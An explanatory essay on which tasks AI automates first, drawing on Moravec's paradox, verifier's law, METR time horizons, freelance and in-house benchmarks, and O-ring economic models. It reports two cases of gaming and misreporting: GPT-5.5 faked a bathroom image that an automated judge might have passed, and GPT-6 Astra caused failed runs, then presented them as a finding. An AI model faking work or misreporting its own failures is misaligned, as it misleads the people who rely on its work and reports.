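A failure at AI research itself could count against forecasts that general AI is near. Suppose that after several more generations of models, agents still couldn't produce original AI research that experts accept. If this failure had a 20% chance of happening with general AI near and an 80% chance otherwise, someone who began at even odds would now think it 80% likely that general AI isn't near. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with newer models, which may provide this evidence. It would also count against these forecasts if a company handed most of its research to AI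 and progress barely sped up.

Wiblin says he would change his views a lot if Andon Labs' shops began to turn a profit and compete with shops that people manage, because that would suggest AI could do entire jobs. It would also help to measure clean and messy tasks on a common scale. If AI's performance on messy tasks fell further behind its performance on clean ones with each new model, that would be a much better reason to doubt the forecasts than any single task AI still does badly.

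## Which tasks are automated first

Lenders were using statistical credit scores decades before deep learning worked well. Retailers also automated demand forecasting early, first with simple statistical formulas and later with boosted trees, while neural networks trailed on the same kind of data. Both tasks were automated early even though deep learning was weak at them, because a firm needs only one method that works, and it doesn't have to be a neural network.

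Analysts still had to do the work around the prediction, such as deciding what counts as a default, rejecting leaked columns and choosing a realistic test. Data-science agents now attempt this work too, but they still make many mistakes.

A method's rank on a leaderboard is a poor guide to which tasks will be automated first. People who study automation have proposed better guides: how hard the task is for people, how easily a computer can check the result, and how much of the necessary context is written down.

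### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. He argued that evolution had refined perception and movement over a very long time, so people do both effortlessly and underrate their difficulty, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. Moravec's paradox implies that calculation and desk work will be automated before manual work. Credit scoring fits this pattern because it can involve weighing 10,000 past loans, which people can't do in their heads.

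A rough test comes from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which compared AI progress on nine benchmarks and on Tesla's self-driving software. For most of them METR estimated a 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. The underlying formula is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β* log₂(*h*/*t*)))

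Here *h* is the horizon, *t* is the time a person needs, and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks, *β* was about 0.6. With that value, a system with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 77% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

| Domain | Horizon in the first half of 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, software | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
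| Operating a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | measured differently | about 20 months |

These figures are noisy, and METR had to estimate human timings for several benchmarks that had none. But the difference in growth rates is large enough to matter. Over five years, doubling every four months multiplies a horizon by about 33,000, while the self-driving rate multiplies it by eight.

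Operating a computer was different because it started far behind but improved as fast as the leaders. A 50-fold gap is between five and six doublings, or about two years at four months each. There are signs that it caught up on roughly that schedule. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe tests on Slay the Spire, a card-based strategy game in which the AI has to click the right things on a screen for long stretches. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20%, compared with an estimated 85% for top players.

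METR's measurements can no longer establish how far apart the domains are. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because METR's software tasks have become too easy for the strongest models.

Moravec's paradox correctly describes the broad contrast between proving theorems and driving, but it doesn't distinguish between kinds of physical work. Toner points out that some laboratories already make and test new materials automatically when the work consists of mixing powders or liquids and measuring the result. Research that involves building unusual parts by hand is much harder to automate. The paradox also explains little about desk work that is easy for people but hard for AI. One of Toner's examples is planning a child's summer around day camps, week-long camps and friends' plans, which takes no great intellect and hardly any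 perception.

### Ease of checking

No program can check whether a schedule of summer camps is good. In 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed "verifier's law", that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily the result can be verified. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly said that neural networks automate what people can verify, whereas older software automated what they could specify.

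The reason lies in reinforcement learning, the kind of training behind most of the recent progress in mathematics and code. In a simplified version it works like this:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, say eight.
2. A program scores each attempt, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two are right, the average score is 0.25.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make each attempt more or less likely, in proportion to its score minus the average. The two right attempts get +0.75 each and the six wrong ones get −0.25 each.
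4. The computer repeats this with many other problems.

Nobody has to show the model a solution, so it can learn to solve problems its developers can't. But if all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. And if the program accepts bad answers, training makes them more common.

Mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a test suite can score an attempt in seconds, advanced fastest in 2025 and 2026, as this guide predicts. Credit scoring fits too, since every loan is eventually repaid or not. Self-driving fits less well, because progress has been slow even though a crash, or a driver grabbing the wheel, is a clear signal of failure. Wei's version of the law allows for this by requiring checks that are fast and can be done in large numbers, which crashes don't provide, but each added condition makes the law harder to refute.

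Tasks can also be automated without checkable results. Language models could draft passable letters and summaries before developers trained them on tasks with checkable results, because there was a huge amount of text to imitate. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers to measure AI performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks, derived from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. AI mostly improved continuously across many tasks at once, with little sign of abrupt jumps in narrow groups. That is hard to reconcile with the view that checkable tasks are automated one after another while AI makes no progress on the rest. The study covers only tasks that a language model could plausibly do, so it isn't evidence about driving or laboratory work.

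### Context that someone has written down

Toner expects AI to stay uneven partly because a model can only use information it can get, and much of what people know about their jobs isn't written down. METR cautions against reading too much into its time horizons for the same reason. Its tasks are self-contained, and the people whose completion times it measured had no more background than the AI did. An eight-hour horizon therefore corresponds to what a new hire or outside contractor could do in eight hours, not what someone who knows the project could do. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when a program scored it.

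If missing context were the main obstacle, AI should do well whenever someone supplies the context. Two sets of tests on real work can be used to check this.

#### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects for which clients had already paid a freelancer. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it has 240 projects from 23 fields, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, totaling over 6,000 hours of work. The median project took a person about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale AI, which built the test with the Center for AI Safety. Each project comes with a brief and all the input files. The automation rate is the share of projects on which human judges rate the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

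The best agent had a rate of 2.5% when the index came out in late 2025. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some of the gain may come from better software around the models, including a second agent that criticises the first one's work until the work passes its review. The top rate rose about sixfold in under a year, which is fast progress, but the best system still failed on about five projects in six, even with the context supplied.

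A project's length did not predict whether AI could do it. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a fast-moving game, which a skilled person does quickly. Even in software, length is an imperfect predictor. On METR's tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of a little over two hours always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It is therefore reasonable to expect AI to automate shorter tasks first in programming, but not in freelance work generally.

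The index also shows how hard some work is to check. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it until it passed earlier models' projects about as often as people did. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. Even if the judge passed every project that people accepted, people had rejected about two-thirds of the projects it passed. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and the judge would have had to open the underlying 3D model to detect this. Training a model against this judge would mostly reward unacceptable work, which may be one reason design has progressed more slowly than code.

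#### Epoch AI's own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own employees' jobs. The tasks covered five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had roughly the context a new hire would get, along with a workspace and a Google account, and got one attempt without human help.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65% of the points on Epoch AI's marking scheme. They did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at work that required using judgment or picking up a style from examples. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as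 an important finding about the models.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index. So a high general score doesn't guarantee work that a particular employer would accept.

Hong and colleagues had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one at the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The remaining tasks were therefore selected partly because AI hadn't yet mastered them, and a verdict of "none" doesn't mean that AI could do none of the organisation's work. The chart also suggests which tasks are automated first, since it was a small, well-defined task whose result a person can judge at a glance.

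Neither test covers a whole job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks. It concludes that their tasks are too self-contained for even high scores to show that AI could automate a digital profession from end to end.

### How one weak step holds back a job

An output that meets 65% of the requirements doesn't save 65% of the work because, as Hong and colleagues note, someone still has to find and fix each mistake. The same problem arises between the steps of a job, where it can be severe.

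Suppose a job has ten steps that take an hour each. If AI does nine of them instantly and a person still does the tenth, the job takes one hour instead of ten. Better AI can't shorten the job further unless it helps with the tenth step.

One unreliable step can make a whole job unreliable. If each of ten steps succeeds 99% of the time and the job fails when any step does, the job succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If one step drops to 50%, the probability falls to 0.99⁹ × 0.5, or about 46%. Making the other nine steps perfect would raise it only to 50%.

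Economists call this an O-ring model, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Michael Kremer introduced it in 1993. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor as saying that when automation makes some steps cheaper or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable. Suppose a person can raise the success rate of one step in the ten-step job by 10 points. If the other nine steps each succeed 80% of the time, this adds 1.3 points to the success rate of the whole job. If AI has raised those nine to 99%, the same improvement adds 9.1 points.

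Gans and Goldfarb (2026) build a model of automation on this idea in *O-Ring Automation*. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among all the tasks, whose qualities multiply together. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others, an effect Gans and Goldfarb call the "focus" mechanism.

Automating a task can improve the overall result even if the machine does that task worse than a person, because the person gains time for other tasks. Suppose a worker has nine hours for three tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the overall result is the product of the three qualities. Spending three hours on each task gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If a machine does one of the tasks with a quality of only 2, the worker can spend 4.5 hours on each of the other two, and the result rises to 2 × 4.5 × 4.5 = 40.5.

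The model also implies that firms may have to automate several tasks together or none. Suppose a job has two steps and is worth $100 if both are done right. A person gets each step right half the time, and a machine does 90% of the time. The job's expected value is $25 with no machines, $45 with one and $81 with two. If each machine costs $25 per job, using one loses $5 and using two gains $6, compared with using none. A machine that improves gradually could therefore go unused for years and then take over both steps at once.

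Common measures of how "exposed" a job is to AI in effect add up the tasks AI can do. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that these measures will overstate how many workers AI displaces. A job in which AI can do nine tasks out of ten looks 90% exposed, but it still needs a person to do the tenth, and that person's pay may even rise.

All of this assumes that the firm knows which step is weak, and the consultants in the jagged frontier experiment often didn't. Gans treats this as a separate problem in a model of "artificial jagged intelligence", in which tasks lie along a line and the AI has the answers only at scattered points. It has to estimate the answers between those points, and its estimates are worst in wide gaps. If one gap is 1 unit wide and another is 9, the average gap is 5. But 90% of the tasks fall in the wide one, so the average task falls in a gap of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1, or 8.2 units.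 Users will run into more errors than the average gap suggests, and if they can't tell where the gaps are, they have to check everything.

### Can firms work around weak steps?

The main objection to these models is that they hold the job fixed, but firms can change it. Lenders, for example, put applicants' details into standard forms that a scoring formula could use, used the formula to decide the clear cases, and sent the doubtful ones to a person. This let them automate most decisions without first solving the hardest ones.

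*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models production as a sequence of steps and assumes that a firm can join neighbouring steps into one block for AI to carry out. Whether it pays to automate a step then depends on whether the firm can include neighbouring steps in the same block.

A step that AI does poorly may be automated earlier than its difficulty suggests if AI does the steps before and after it well, while an easy step surrounded by human work may wait. Suppose a job has three steps, and a person needs 10 minutes to check AI's work each time AI hands it over. If AI does the first and third steps and the person does the second in 15 minutes, the job takes the person 35 minutes. If AI does all three, the person checks only once, and even with another 10 minutes to repair a poor second step, the total is 20 minutes. The firm therefore saves time by giving AI the middle step, although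 the person is better at it.

Developers can also fix the weak step. Mollick's *The Shape of AI* borrows the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for a single problem that holds back a whole system. Its example is slide decks, which AI made poorly for years because it had to build them out of code. The quality jumped when Google's image generator became good enough to draw whole slides. But better models do little to shorten bottlenecks outside AI, such as clinical trials and regulatory approval.

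Predictions of how long weak steps will last across a whole economy depend on what a model assumes about investment. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti study "weak links", tasks that other tasks can't easily replace. In their model, automation speeds up growth only slowly because the tasks left to people continue to limit output. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) instead assumes that capital can flow to the tasks for which AI has the least data. When tasks are poor enough substitutes for one another, those with the least data become the most profitable to improve, and the economy approaches full automation. This result describes the distant limit and doesn't include a date.

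Physical work is the usual candidate for a weak link that is never automated. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds physical work to a growth model and distinguishes two cases. If computing power stays finite, people can keep physical jobs because automating them costs too much. If computing power grows without limit, people keep those jobs only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate. Slow progress in self-driving is evidence that such tasks are expensive to automate, but not that automating them is impossible.

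In office work, the steps that AI does badly are becoming harder to identify. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (November 2026), Mollick wrote that the model's remaining gaps were no longer mainly simple errors or made-up facts. Mollick called it almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but added that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.
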